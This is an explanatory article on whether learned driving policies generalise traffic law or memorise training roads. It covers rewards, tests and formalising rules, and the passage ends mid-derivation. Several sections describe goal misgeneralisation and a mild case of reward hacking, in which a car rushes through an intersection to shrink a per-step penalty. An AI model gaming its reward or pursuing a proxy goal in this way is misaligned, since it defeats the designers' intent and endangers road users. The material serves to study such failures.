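# Do Learned Driving Policies Generalise Traffic Law or Memorise Their Training Scenarios?

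## How does a driving policy come to follow traffic rules at all?

A driving policy is a function that takes in what a vehicle observes and returns a driving action, such as braking or steering left. Programmers can write one by hand, but many researchers now train one instead, usually as a neural network, which is a function with a very large number of adjustable parameters. Training changes these parameters a little with each piece of experience. If the car stops at a red light, it does so because stopping earned a better score in training, or because the drivers whose behaviour the network copied also stopped, not because someone programmed the traffic code into it. Such a policy may obey the law wherever the law applies, or it may just repeat what worked on the roads it trained on. The two can look alike for a long time.

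In reinforcement learning (RL), the policy acts, receives a score, and changes to increase its total score. Imitation learning trains the policy to copy example driving, so it needs no score.

### A car at a roundabout

In *Intelligent Roundabout Insertion using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Capasso, Bacchiani and Molinari (2020) trained a policy to enter a roundabout and yield to the traffic already on it. They trained it on a synthetic copy of a real roundabout with three entries.

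At each moment their policy receives an observation, most of which is a simplified overhead picture of the 50 by 50 metres around the car. The picture has four layers: the drivable surface, the path the car should take, the vehicles, and the stop line. The rest of the observation is the car's own speed and a few other numbers. The observation contains no explicit information about who has priority. The policy then chooses among three actions: go in, stop at the line, or creep forward at no more than half the target speed. It does this by giving each action a probability, written π(a|s) for action a in situation s.

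The policy receives a reward after each action, which is a single number and may be negative. An episode is one attempt at the roundabout, from the approach until the car gets through, crashes or runs out of time. Capasso and colleagues gave a reward of +1 for a safe finish and −1 for running out of time. For a crash, they subtracted between 0.2 and 2, depending on how aggressive they had set the driving to be in that episode. They also subtracted a small amount at each moment when the car followed too closely or cut in front of a vehicle already in the roundabout.

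RL does not maximise the next reward. It maximises the return, the sum of all rewards still to come, with later ones counting for less:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward that arrives after 60 steps keeps about 55 per cent of its value.

Some invented figures illustrate how this affects yielding. Our car is about to enter a roundabout as another car approaches. If ours enters at once, it has a 70 per cent chance of finishing in 40 steps and a 30 per cent chance of crashing after 5 steps, which carries a penalty of 2. If it waits, it finishes safely in 60 steps. Leaving out the smaller rewards, waiting is worth 0.55 and entering is worth −0.10, so the car should wait. On an empty roundabout there is no crash risk and entering is worth 0.67, so the car should go.

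### How penalties change the policy

The car does not know these averages. It has to find them by trying, and the simplest recipe for that is an algorithm called REINFORCE, which Santana (2025), in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, derives step by step. After an episode, each parameter θ moves by

change in θ = η × G × (slope of ln π(a|s) with respect to θ)

where η is a small step size. In words: if the return was good, make the action just taken more likely in that situation, and if it was bad, make it less likely.

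In a simple example, a single parameter θ sets the chance that the car waits when another car is coming, through the formula 1/(1 + e^−θ). It starts at zero, so the car waits half the time. With a learning rate of η = 0.1, entering and crashing, for a return of −1.9, raises θ by 0.095 and the chance of waiting from 50 to only 52.4 per cent. An entry in which nothing goes wrong lowers θ by 0.033, slightly more than the 0.027 by which a successful wait raises it. The car therefore learns to yield only because crashes are heavily penalised and happen often enough. Averaged over many attempts, θ rises, and after thousands of episodes the car waits nearly every time.

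This calculation accounts for crashes but not for traffic law. With the same figures, entering becomes the better choice once the risk of a crash falls below about 5 per cent, which will happen if the other drivers brake reliably. The policy then learns to push in, because failing to yield brings no penalty unless there is a collision. The extra penalty for cutting in is meant to prevent this, and Capasso and colleagues call their reward shaping essential for learning right of way. Other designs omit that penalty. The roundabout task in *Self-Awareness Safety of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Road Traffic Junction Driving* (2022) gives circulating vehicles priority, but its stated reward is 0.5 for driving at top speed and −1 for a collision, so a car that yields does so because yielding avoids crashes.

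Penalties can also fail to produce the intended behaviour. When Capasso and colleagues trained with a different algorithm, A2C, the policy settled on going in every time, whatever the traffic. This habit was passable, and the policy never improved on it. A badly balanced reward can also favour the wrong act. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner, 2024) describes a car stuck behind an obstacle, where the penalties for standing still can add up until they exceed the penalty for crashing.

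A policy could in principle be a table with one row for each situation. As Santana points out, a table has no direct way to generalise, because a crash at one roundabout would change only the row for that situation. A neural network uses the same parameters for every situation, so a crash at one roundabout changes what the car does at all of them, and at traffic lights too. This sharing is what makes it possible for the policy to learn general rules. But the update does not specify whether the crash was due to the approaching car, the stop line or the bend of that particular road, since all three were in the observation.

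### Learning by copying

Imitation learning starts from recordings of an expert, human or scripted, that pair each situation with the action the expert took. In the simplest version, behavioural cloning, training adjusts the policy's parameters until it gives high probability to the expert's actions. At the roundabout, the recordings would show drivers who mostly waited for a gap, so the policy would learn to wait as well.

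A policy that copies recorded drivers learns the law only indirectly, through their behaviour. If some of them rolled over the line without looking, those moments go into the training set like any others, with no penalty to mark them as wrong. Copying has a second weakness, covariate shift, which Santana explains. If the car stops a metre further forward than any recorded driver did, it is in a situation that the recordings do not cover. Its next action is therefore a little worse, which takes it even further from the recorded situations, and the errors compound. In a remedy called DAgger, the policy drives, an expert supplies the right action for each situation it got into, and the policy is retrained on the enlarged set.

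Researchers test both RL and imitation policies, partly because RL needs a great many crashes and therefore a simulator, while imitation can use recordings of real traffic. Comparing them also helps explain why policies break rules. An RL policy may break a rule because the reward left it out, and an imitation policy may do so because the drivers it learned from broke it. If both kinds follow a rule on familiar roads but break it on new ones, these explanations are less plausible, and the more likely cause is how the network generalises. The two approaches are also becoming less distinct. *Fine-tuning is Not Enough* (2026), for example, proposes a framework in which imitation and RL work in parallel.

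### What a traffic rule contains

A traffic rule has more structure than "wait when a car is coming". Under rule 185 in the Highway Code's *Roundabouts* section, which applies in England, Scotland and Wales, a driver reaching a roundabout should give priority to traffic approaching from the right, unless signs, markings or lights direct otherwise. That sentence has four parts:

- whom it binds: a driver who has reached the roundabout and is not yet on it
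- in what circumstances: traffic is approaching from the right
- what it requires: let that traffic go first
- its exceptions: a sign, a marking or a light directs otherwise

Computer scientists who translate such rules into logic often combine the four into two. *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (2020) separates a premise, which states when the rule applies, from a conclusion, which states what the driver must do, and includes the exceptions in the premise. *Extending Urban Multi-Lane Spatial Logic to Formalise Road Junction Rules* (2021) treats the British duty at broken white lines the same way: whenever a vehicle enters a junction with a broken white line or a give-way sign, it gives way to traffic on the main road.

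In the *Australian Road Rules* (2023), giving way generally means that the driver must "slow down and, if necessary, stop to avoid a collision". At a roundabout, this duty falls on the driver who is entering, so a driver who forces someone else to brake has not met it. The rules on when to give way vary from place to place. The Queensland Government tells drivers to give way to any car already on the roundabout, whether on the left or the right, while the British wording singles out traffic from the right. The two wordings require the same behaviour in most scenes, so a policy trained under one would probably be hard to distinguish from a policy trained under the other.

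The Australian text contains many exceptions. A driver pulling out from the side of the road must give way to vehicles in the lane, but a public bus driver need not if the other driver must already give way to the bus and the move is safe. Nobody may drive in an emergency stopping lane except in certain cases, such as to avoid a collision.

Some rules also grant permission. *Specification and Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2021) formalises both the duty to yield to traffic already inside a roundabout and the permission to enter without yielding if there is none. Legal logicians distinguish obligations, prohibitions and permissions, and the *Proceedings of the International Workshop on Methodologies for Translating Legal Norms* (2023) include a scheme for traffic rules in which contrary evidence can defeat a rule that would otherwise hold. A car that stops at every empty roundabout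 doesn't break the duty to yield, but it fails to use the permission to enter.

A car could instead follow a regularity, such as slowing down near curved kerbs, which roundabout entries usually have. It would slow at every entry it trained on, let most circulating cars go past, and collect few penalties. On those roads, its record could match that of a car that yields because someone is coming.

A policy that has learned to slow for curved kerbs will slow unnecessarily on an ordinary bend. A mini-roundabout marked only with paint may have no curved kerb, but the duty to yield still applies. Where a roundabout's markings allow entry without giving way, the policy will still respond to the kerb. Human drivers also rely on cues like this, which does little harm as long as the cue and the duty occur together. But if they always occur together in the training set, training does not favour learning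 the duty over the cue.

### Where researchers run the tests

Most of the evidence comes from a handful of simulators and benchmarks, and the names recur.

- CARLA is a simulator of three-dimensional towns with realistic graphics, lighting and weather.
- MetaDrive, which Li, Peng and colleagues (2021), in *MetaDrive*, introduced, assembles an unlimited supply of new maps from blocks such as curves, ramps and roundabouts, and can also import real ones.
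- highway-env is a light simulator with simplified vehicle motion, in which the policy typically chooses broad manoeuvres such as a lane change.
- nuPlan builds its tests from recordings of real city driving and can run them in closed loop, so that the policy's own actions determine what it meets next.
- NAVSIM also starts from real recordings, but in its original form it scores a few seconds of proposed driving, and the other vehicles do not react.
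- Bench2Drive runs inside CARLA and consists of short routes, each of which centres on one kind of situation, such as a merge or an emergency vehicle.

### Why a few roundabouts are not enough

A traffic law covers an open-ended set of situations. According to NRMA's *roundabout rules explained*, a guide from an Australian motoring association, the road rules do not change with the size of the roundabout. The duty to yield also still applies when the road is wet or there are five exits. Training can't come close to covering that range. Just ten features of a roundabout (number of entries, width, speed of the traffic and so on), with five possible values each, give almost ten million combinations, without counting interactions between cars. Capasso and colleagues trained on one roundabout, and even much larger efforts sample only a small fraction of the possible situations.

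A learner who yields correctly at two or three roundabouts on a forty-minute driving test is licensed to drive through any roundabout, because the examiner assumes that a person who yields there has understood yielding. Making the same assumption about a trained policy requires evidence, and there is some reason for doubt. When Li and colleagues trained RL policies on a single map, the policies did markedly worse on maps they had not seen, a drop that researchers call the generalisation gap.

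## What would show that a policy learned the rule and not the scenes?

The size of that gap depends on which roads count as unseen. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) sets out a framework for deciding this. "Zero-shot" means the policy gets no further training on the test roads.

### Training scenarios and test scenarios

Researchers usually write an RL problem as a Markov decision process, which consists of the possible situations, the possible actions, a reward function, and the probability of each next situation given the current one and the action taken. A contextual Markov decision process adds a context, which stays fixed during an episode and can change between episodes. In driving, the context is the scenario: the layout, the weather, the road surface, the traffic and the destination. A single contextual process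 therefore describes a family of scenarios.

The researcher picks one set of contexts for training, C_train, and another for testing, C_test. If R(π, C) is the average return of policy π over the contexts in C, the generalisation gap is

gap(π) = R(π, C_train) − R(π, C_test)

For traffic law, the compliance rate makes more sense as a measure than the return. The compliance rate is the percentage of times the policy obeys a rule when that rule applies. A policy that yields 98 per cent of the times it should in training and 80 per cent in testing has a gap of 18 percentage points.

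A small gap between training and test performance doesn't prove much by itself. Kirk and colleagues point out that a policy acting at random is likely to have a gap of zero, and that an easy test set can hide a real drop. They recommend using the gap only to supplement test performance. Even the two together can mislead here, since a car that never leaves the stop line has a gap of zero and never fails to yield.

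It also matters whether the test roads are new examples of a familiar type or a new type. Suppose the training roundabouts all have three or four entries, and traffic moves at 30 to 50 km/h around the three-entry ones but always at 30 around the four-entry ones. A new three-entry roundabout with traffic at 40 would require interpolation. A four-entry roundabout with traffic at 50 combines values that the policy has only encountered separately, which Kirk and colleagues call combinatorial interpolation. A six-entry roundabout would require extrapolation.

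Many benchmarks generate their environments from random seeds and hold some seeds back for testing. According to Kirk and colleagues, this is a weak test of generalisation, because it shows little more than that the policy hasn't memorised its training environments. A seed also sets everything at once, so the researcher can't change only the number of entries to a roundabout. Kirk and colleagues also see no reason to expect standard RL to generalise correctly to parameter values entirely outside the training range. A policy's failure at a kind of junction it never met in training is therefore weak evidence that it memorised its training roundabouts.

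A policy can fail even on its own training roads. *Bad Habits* (2023) describes "policy confounding", in which an agent that keeps following the same trajectories learns correlations that hold only on those trajectories. A car that always reaches a roundabout in the same lane might learn to brake at a particular lamp post, and then brake late when it arrives in another lane. *Breaking Habits* (2025) distinguishes this problem, out-of-trajectory generalisation, from coping with a changed environment. A careful tester would therefore also start the car from unusual positions on familiar roads.

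### Why the training roads fit more than one rule

Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) argue in *Goal Misgeneralization* that the difficulty arises because two settings of a network's parameters can both do well in training but behave differently afterwards. Which one training finds depends on the network's built-in tendencies and on chance, such as its random starting values. At the roundabout, one setting might make the car give way to circulating traffic, while another might make it slow down at curved kerbs.

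Watching the policy for longer on the same roads won't show whether it learned the rule or the scenes. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, prove a version of this for agents that act on an internal model of the world. In their example, a medical AI chooses treatments for a disease that blood pressure influences. Two different internal models fit everything an observer has seen, but they lead to opposite treatments once a second drug fixes the patient's blood pressure. Past behaviour can still sometimes rule out certain actions under a new condition, more easily if that condition was common in training.

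Training can fail to correct a policy if the revealing scenarios are too rare. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) give a condition under which this can happen for a true goal and a proxy goal, which here could be yielding and slowing for kerbs. They call a scenario non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the true goal, so training there never discourages the proxy. Suppose that a share α of training scenarios do distinguish the two goals, that returns lie between 0 and 1, and that training stops within ε of the best possible average return. If α ≤ ε, training can end with a policy that pursues the proxy.

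Ignoring the true goal lowers the reward by at most 1 in each distinguishing scenario, and so by at most α on average, where α is the share of training scenarios that are distinguishing. If one training roundabout in 200 has no curved kerb, relying on the kerb instead of the rule lowers the average reward by at most 0.005. Training that gets within 0.01 of the optimum may therefore never remove the habit.

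The theorem shows only that this can happen. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested for it in CoinRun, a video game in which an agent crosses obstacles to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When they moved it elsewhere, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end, still avoiding the obstacles. Placing the coin at random in just 2 per cent of training levels made the agent much more likely to collect it. In a maze game, though, the agent kept heading for the corner where the cheese had been in training, until training was changed to place the cheese across quite a large region. So there is no fixed share of unusual roundabouts that would be enough.

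This is goal misgeneralisation, in which the agent keeps its skills in a new setting but pursues something other than the intended goal. Langosco and colleagues give two conditions for it. Training must be varied enough to produce robust skills, and some proxy must correlate with the reward during training but not afterwards. Where training is not varied enough, RL algorithms tend to memorise simple sequences of actions. Adding more roundabouts to the training may therefore stop the memorising but leave a car that drives well and follows the wrong cue. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves that training in any environment that is ambiguous between two goals may result in goal misgeneralisation.

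Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose training on whichever scenarios leave the policy furthest below the best achievable return. These would include roundabouts without kerbs until the policy handled them correctly. In their grid-world experiments, this made goal misgeneralisation less common but did not always prevent it. The method also needs a reward that is correct in those unusual scenarios, which is hard to specify because traffic law has many exceptions.

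It would help to know in advance which cue a network will prefer. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to find coloured shapes in mazes, then offered them pairs of objects in 276 new environments. For about 90 per cent of held-out pairs, a simple ranking of the objects correctly predicted which one an agent would pick more often. Shape usually mattered more than colour, and preferences from an early stage of training survived a later one. But when Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line and then offered it a yellow gem and a red line, it chose the gem 89 per cent of the time, following colour over shape. The preferred cue seems to depend on the details of the task, so it would be risky to guess which one a driving policy will use at a roundabout.

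A policy can have trouble on unseen roads even when it can observe everything it needs. In *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021) imagine a robot that has to find the otters in a zoo. It can read a map, or it can peek through the windows, which works 95 per cent of the time in every zoo. Standard RL learns to use the map, because the robot can learn to read every training zoo's map perfectly. In a new zoo it will misread some maps, and if that happens more than 5 per cent of the time, peeking would have been better. The map still shows where the otters are, but a robot that has seen too few maps can't read it reliably, so the location is effectively hidden.

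Ghosh and colleagues call this an epistemic POMDP, a decision process with partly hidden information, in this case which of the worlds compatible with its training the agent is in. They prove that a policy trained in the standard way can do arbitrarily worse in testing than the best policy available from the same experience. Creeping forward at an unfamiliar entry is a car's equivalent of peeking, and it was one of the three actions open to Capasso and colleagues' policy. A policy that has memorised a handful of roundabouts gains little from creeping at them, so training does little to teach it when creeping is wise.

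### Five tests

The most obvious test is to run the policy on a road layout it did not see in training. If it still complies with traffic law, it did not depend on the particular roads it trained on. A sharp drop in compliance is ambiguous, because the policy may have memorised those roads or the new layout may lie too far outside the training range.

A policy can do well in a new city, on some benchmarks, without current information about other road users. *Driving on Memory* (Löwens, Funke and Condurache, 2026) studied a planner trained largely by imitation. The planner's score in Pittsburgh rose from 39.0 to 42.7 when that city was removed from its training data, so memorised streets did not explain its performance. The study then replaced the planner's live camera images with stored impressions of earlier drives past the same spot, which contain the road but not the current traffic, and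 retrained it on those. The retrained planner scored 91.1 on the first version of NAVSIM, against 93.7 with cameras. On Bench2Drive, which has longer closed-loop routes, the same change cut the driving score from 61.0 to 34.7.

**Changing only the legally relevant feature** is a more direct check. In this paired test, the tester runs the same scenario twice, once with a car approaching from the right and once without it. If the policy waits both times, the approaching car was not its reason for waiting. Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, hid the stop lines from an RL policy in 63 scenarios where two cars were due to meet. Who yielded to whom changed in only one scenario, so there is no sign that the policy was using the lines. A pass shows that the action depends on the feature, at least in the scenarios tested.

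One test changes **only legally irrelevant features**, such as the kerb, the buildings or the light. The policy's action should stay the same. If it changes, the policy has been relying on a shortcut, a cue that accompanied the right behaviour in training but was not the reason for it. Passing this test alone is weak evidence that the policy learned the rule, because a policy that ignores all other traffic also passes easily.

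Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Leaderboard*, tested both kinds of change on six released driving policies, a mixed group not limited to RL. They edited real street images and measured two distances. F is how far the planned path moves when a pedestrian is edited out, and I is how far it moves when the scene is re-lit to look like night. A policy that responds to pedestrians and ignores lighting has an F much larger than its I. For all six policies, the average F was smaller than the average I.

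Yang and colleagues also identified 787 cases in which the path planned without the pedestrian would have come within a metre of that person. The pedestrian's presence shifted the plan by at least half a metre and added at least half a metre of clearance in only 15 of these cases (1.9 per cent). One policy planned to cover only half the distance a human driver did, which keeps a car away from pedestrians whether or not it has detected them. The 1.9 per cent figure is a poor result for policies that people compare by leaderboard rank, but the policies only proposed paths and never drove them, so some might have braked later.

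The next test is **a situation where breaking the rule is advantageous**, such as a roundabout entry where the circulating driver always brakes in time. A policy that yields only to avoid crashes will push in there. Before attributing the failure to the policy, the tester should work out which choice would have earned more training reward. If pushing in earns more, a perfectly trained policy will push in, and the fault is in the reward. If waiting earns more and the policy still pushes in, it has learned something narrower than the reward was meant to teach.

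The last test is whether the policy handles a lawful exception, such as a roundabout where a marking lets traffic enter without giving way. Kirk and colleagues list attention to exceptions as one form of generalisation, under the name "overgeneralisation". Shah and colleagues found a failure of this kind outside driving. They gave a language model ten examples of evaluating an expression with two unknowns, and each example required asking the user for the missing values. The model then replied "What's 6?" when asked to evaluate 6 + 2.

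A car that gives way despite the marking has also over-applied its rule. But if no training scenario contained such a marking, "always give way" and "give way unless a marking directs otherwise" fitted the training equally well, so the failure shows a gap in the training set. Passing the test is good evidence that the policy learned the exception only if the location was new, since the policy could have memorised the places where the exception held.

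### What else could explain a violation

Suppose a car fails one of these tests by entering in front of another vehicle. A wrongly learned rule is one explanation among at least five:

- **Poor vehicle control.** The car braked for the other vehicle but slid over the line. The record of its actions will show the braking.
- **Failed perception.** It would have yielded but didn't detect the other car in the fog. The tester can supply the true positions of all vehicles and run the scenario again.
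- **Information missing from the observation.** The map that Sisask and colleagues used represents stop signs and yield signs by the same kind of line. A policy that sees only that line cannot treat the two signs differently, however long it trains.
- **A reward that never asked for compliance.** Sisask and colleagues gave no penalty for crossing a stop line, so driving over one on an empty road cost their policy nothing.
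- **A wrongly learned rule.** The policy had the skill and the information, the reward favoured yielding, and it still followed something else.

A recorded violation is sometimes the fault of the tester's definition rather than the policy. Sisask and colleagues found that CARLA recorded red-light violations against cars that had crossed the line before the light turned red. Their own training did not penalise such crossings.

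It is hardest to tell a missing skill from a wrong goal. Shah and colleagues count a network as capable of a task if, with a little extra tuning, it learns the task quickly compared with learning it from scratch. By that test, a car that needs only a few examples to start yielding on wet roads already had the ability and wasn't using it. Their example of the difference is an agent that learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert partner. It got stuck when they turned its picture upside down, which is a failure of capability. Its goal was wrong when they gave it a partner that took the wrong order, because it followed skilfully and kept collecting penalties that it could observe.

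The remedies differ too. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) points out that a better model of how the world behaves should reduce capability failures but can make goal misgeneralisation worse, because the agent plans more competently towards the wrong goal. For example, a car that has learned only to avoid collisions would use better control to squeeze into smaller gaps.

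### Two policies with the same training record

All figures in this example are invented. Two policies each yield 98 per cent of the time at their training roundabouts, which all have curved kerbs. One, the kerb policy, slows for the kerb and lets cars go past. The other, the traffic policy, tracks the other cars and waits when a crash looks likely. A tester runs each test 200 times.

| Test | Correct behaviour | Kerb policy | Traffic policy |
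|---|---|---|---|
| New five-entry roundabouts with curved kerbs | Yield | 96% | 95% |
| Same entry with and without an approaching car | Wait only if the car is there | 5% | 92% |
| Curved kerb replaced by a painted line | Yield as before | 43% | 96% |
| Approaching driver always brakes in time | Yield anyway | 97% | 55% |
| Marking allows entry without giving way | Go | 3% | 38% |

On the new roundabouts, the kerb policy has a generalisation gap of 2 points and the traffic policy has a gap of 3. With 200 runs, each figure is uncertain by about 3 points either way, so this test can't distinguish them. Either removing the approaching car or repainting the kerb is enough to show the difference.

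The kerb policy does far better when breaking the rule is advantageous, but only because it slows down regardless of what the other driver does. A tester who ran only that test would pick the wrong policy. The traffic policy's 55 per cent suggests that it learned to avoid crashes, which usually means yielding, but not always. That would also explain its 38 per cent at the special marking, if it goes whenever the other car visibly slows. Neither policy has learned rule 185, though the traffic policy is much closer.

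### Degrees of generalisation

Neither policy is strictly a memoriser, either. A true memoriser would replay a fixed series of actions at each roundabout from its training and fail at any other. The kerb policy works at every roundabout with the right kind of kerb, including ones that were not in its training, and the traffic policy works more widely still. Memorising and generalising are better thought of as two ends of a scale, with most trained policies somewhere in between.

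Shah and colleagues measured an intermediate case. Their agent earned reward by collecting apples, and picked up shields to protect itself from monsters. They trained it on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were almost always around, so "always prefer shields" worked about as well as "prefer shields while there are monsters". In 200-step episodes, it often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields. It gathered more shields and fewer apples than an agent trained on long episodes, though it still collected some apples. Training on 100-step episodes, which included periods without monsters, almost entirely removed the difference.

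The same policy can also do well on one rule and badly on another. The policy that ignored stop lines in Sisask and colleagues' tests moved into the correct lane before turning in 127 of 128 scenarios. *Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine Tuning Vision Language Action Models* (2026) reports similarly uneven results for an imitation-trained policy tested on rules from the UK Highway Code. The policy kept a safe following distance in 75 to 87 per cent of cases, depending on the conditions, but kept to a safe speed only 43.6 per cent of the time in one scenario. Some of these failures are not due to memorising, since the drivers it copied did not always obey the rules either. After fine-tuning with RL, the policy gave way correctly in every condition tested. This is evidence of generalisation only to the extent that those conditions differed from the ones it trained on, which a tester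 would have to establish separately for each rule.

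## How is a traffic law turned into a reward?

An RL policy can learn a traffic rule from its reward only if the reward encodes that rule. Someone must first turn the legal text into a test that a computer can run at every moment of a drive, and then turn the test's result into a number that training can maximise.

### From legal text to a rule predicate

In *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues (2020) set out the first translation for German law. They extract the rules from legal sources, including the statute, court decisions and lawyers' advice. They then restate each rule more concretely in ordinary language, along with the situation in which it applies. Finally, they write the rule as a formula in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about the order and timing of events.

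Engineers who make a rule concrete must settle questions that the statute leaves open, so a policy trained on the result can at best learn their reading of the law. German law, for example, tells drivers to keep a sufficient distance but gives no figure. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning*, a survey by Manas, Keser and Knoll (2025), describes how the German team relied on court interpretations and on the rule of thumb that the gap in metres should be half the speedometer reading, or 50 metres at 100 km/h. Another project in the survey allows speeding of up to 5 per cent, to match how the police enforce the limit. A third takes its thresholds from hundreds of recorded lane changes.

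Translating a traffic law produces a rule predicate, a test b that equals 1 while the car is breaking the rule and 0 otherwise. In *Learning to Obey Traffic Rules using Constrained Policy Optimization*, Wang, Pillmayer and Althoff (2022) use one for the rule that a car must keep a safe distance from a vehicle ahead in its lane, unless that vehicle has just cut in. The exception gives the driver time to restore a gap that someone else has closed.

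### A fixed penalty

The simplest training signal subtracts a fixed amount at every time step at which a predicate equals 1. Talamini, Bartoli and colleagues (2020), in *On the Impact of the Rules on Autonomous Drive Learning*, used the reward

r = v/v_max − w₁b₁ − w₂b₂ − w₃b₃

where v is the car's speed, v_max is the top speed of 50 (in the simulator's units), and each w is the weight of one rule. A crash carries no penalty of its own, but a crashed car stands still for a while and earns nothing. The three predicates equal 1 in these cases:

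- **Intersection rule:** the car is in an intersection, or less than two car lengths from one, at a speed above 10.
- **Distance rule:** the gap to the car ahead is shorter than the car's braking distance.
- **Right-lane rule:** the car is not in the rightmost lane, although the lane to its right is clear as far as it can see.

Whether obeying the law earns more reward than breaking it depends on the weights. Under the intersection rule alone, a car near an intersection at speed 50 earns 50/50 − w, or 1 − w, in a single time step. At speed 10, which the rule allows, it earns 10/50, or 0.2. Obeying therefore earns more only if w exceeds 0.8. With a weight of 0.5, the speeding car would earn 0.5 per step, and training would teach the policy to speed despite the penalty.

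This comparison leaves out crashes, the other two rules, the time needed to brake and accelerate, and everything that happens after the one step. The last omission makes a large difference. Suppose the fast car crosses the intersection in one step. It loses w once and then spends four steps at full speed on the open road, for a total of 5 − w. The slow car needs all five steps to cross and receives 5 × 0.2 = 1. Slowing down now gives the higher total only if w exceeds 4. Because the penalty applies per time step, a car can reduce it by rushing through, which is a mild case of reward hacking, or collecting reward in a way the designer did not intend. Talamini and colleagues set the weight to 1, which lies between the two thresholds, so the intersection rule alone may not have been enough to make their cars slow down.

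In their experiment, 40 cars drove around a small road network with one central crossing, four three-way junctions, and no traffic lights or roundabouts. All 40 used the same policy, trained with PPO, a widely used RL algorithm. The researchers trained one version with all three weights at 1 and another with all three at 0, and repeated the whole experiment 20 times.

The policies trained with rules drove more slowly and collided less. Talamini and colleagues then varied the number of cars from 10 to 80. Without rules, collisions kept rising across that range. With rules, there were far fewer collisions, but beyond a certain number of cars the roads became congested, and adding more cars did not increase the total distance driven.

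These tests used the training road network and measured speed and collisions, but not a separate compliance rate. The cars may therefore have learned to drive slowly everywhere, which also reduces crashes, rather than to slow down at intersections.

The distance rule makes this quite plausible. A car in this simulator brakes at a rate of 2, so from speed v it needs a distance of v²/4 to stop. When no car is in sight, the formula uses the limit of vision, 50, as the gap and subtracts a car length of 7. Taken literally, the predicate therefore equals 1 at any speed above about 13, even on an empty road. With a weight of 1, no amount of extra speed makes up for that penalty. A car at speed 50 gets 0 per step, compared with 0.26 at speed 13, so a policy that drove slowly around the network would have done well.

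Talamini and colleagues see an advantage in penalties over prohibitions, because a car may have to break the right-lane rule to avoid a crash. But the policy can distinguish a justified violation from a merely convenient one only through the reward. If the penalty's weight is too low, the policy will break the rule whenever doing so saves time.

### A penalty that grows with the violation

A fixed penalty is the same for a car that rolls over a stop line at walking pace and a car that crosses it at 20 km/h. Signal temporal logic (STL), a formal language for statements about quantities that change over time, can grade these violations. It assigns each rule a robustness ρ, which is positive if the car obeyed the rule and negative if it did not. The size of ρ measures by how much the car obeyed or broke the rule.

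*On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics* (Gómez Ruiz, Dang and Donzé, 2026) gives the standard definitions of robustness. The robustness of "x is greater than b" is x − b. For "A and B" it is the smaller of their two robustness values, and for "A or B" it is the larger. "Always" therefore takes the smallest value over the period it covers, and "eventually" takes the largest.

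Suppose a stop-line rule requires that, at some moment in a four-second window, the car is behind the line, less than 2 metres from it, and moving at less than 0.5 m/s. If d is the distance left to the line in metres and v is the speed in m/s, the rule is

φ = eventually within 4 s: (d < 2) and (d > 0) and (v < 0.5)

The table follows an invented car that brakes, stops a metre short of the line, and drives on.

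| Time (s) | d | v | 2 − d | d − 0 | 0.5 − v | Smallest margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 8 | −10.0 | 12.0 | −7.5 | −10.0 |
| 1 | 5.0 | 6 | −3.0 | 5.0 | −5.5 | −5.5 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| 3 | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 4 | −1.0 | 4 | 3.0 | −1.0 | −3.5 | −3.5 |

The car satisfies the rule if it meets the condition at any one moment, so the rule's robustness is the largest number in the last column, ρ = 0.5. It would have been −0.5 if the car had kept rolling at 1 m/s from the two-second mark, and −5.5 if it had stayed at 6 m/s from the one-second mark.

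A graded penalty uses these numbers directly:

R = progress − w × max(0, −ρ)

The rolling car loses 0.5w and the fast car loses 5.5w, while a fixed penalty would take w from both. A penalty that grows with speed helps early in training, because the score improves each time the car crosses the line a little more slowly, even before it learns to stop. But the penalty for a minor violation is small, so unless w is large, the policy may settle on rolling through to save time. The same applies to speeding. In their review of reward functions, Abouelazm and colleagues found no publication that strictly enforced the speed limit. The ones that covered it penalised speeding in proportion to the excess.

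Robustness also depends on the units. With speed in km/h, the tolerance of 0.5 m/s becomes 1.8, and the smallest margin at three seconds becomes 1.0, set by the distance. The robustness has doubled, although the car drove the same way. The designer has to decide how many metres count as much as one km/h, and traffic law doesn't specify this.

Timing is also a problem. RL works best with rewards along the way, but two seconds into the drive, we don't yet know whether the car will stop. Gómez Ruiz and colleagues handle this with an interval that is certain to contain the final robustness. Here it would run from −0.5, the best value so far, to 0.5, the most that any car can score under this rule. When a rule covers a whole drive, the final result is hard to predict from the running values, so they use rules with short windows to guide training and keep the long ones for evaluation.

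### A limit on violations

With either kind of penalty, somebody has to choose w, and the example of the intersection showed how much depends on that choice. A constraint replaces the weight with a limit on violations. Let c equal 1 at each step at which the car breaks a rule, and let C = c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + … be the discounted total. Training then looks for the policy that solves

maximise E[G] subject to E[C] ≤ c_limit

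where E stands for the expected value and G is the return from before. Extra progress can't buy a violation once the limit has been reached. Below the limit, though, violations are free.

Wang and colleagues solve this with a multiplier λ that training adjusts. The policy's parameters change so as to reduce

(L_r + λL_c) / (1 + λ)

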